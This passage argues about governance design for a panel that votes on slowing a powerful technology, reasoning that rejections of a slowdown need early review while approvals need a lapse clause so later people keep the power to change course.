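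The review date should depend on which way the panel votes. If the panel wrongly recommends a slowdown, the review can end it, provided the measure lapses unless parliament renews it. If the panel wrongly rejects one, the review may come after the damage, and in the worst case no one would be left to hold it. A rejection therefore needs an earlier review, perhaps after six months. After an approval, the lapse clause matters more than an early review, because officials and companies will soon depend on a temporary control over a powerful technology. If parliament renews the slowdown without a debate, or the review date passes and no one convenes the review, the arrangement no longer protects later people's power to change course.
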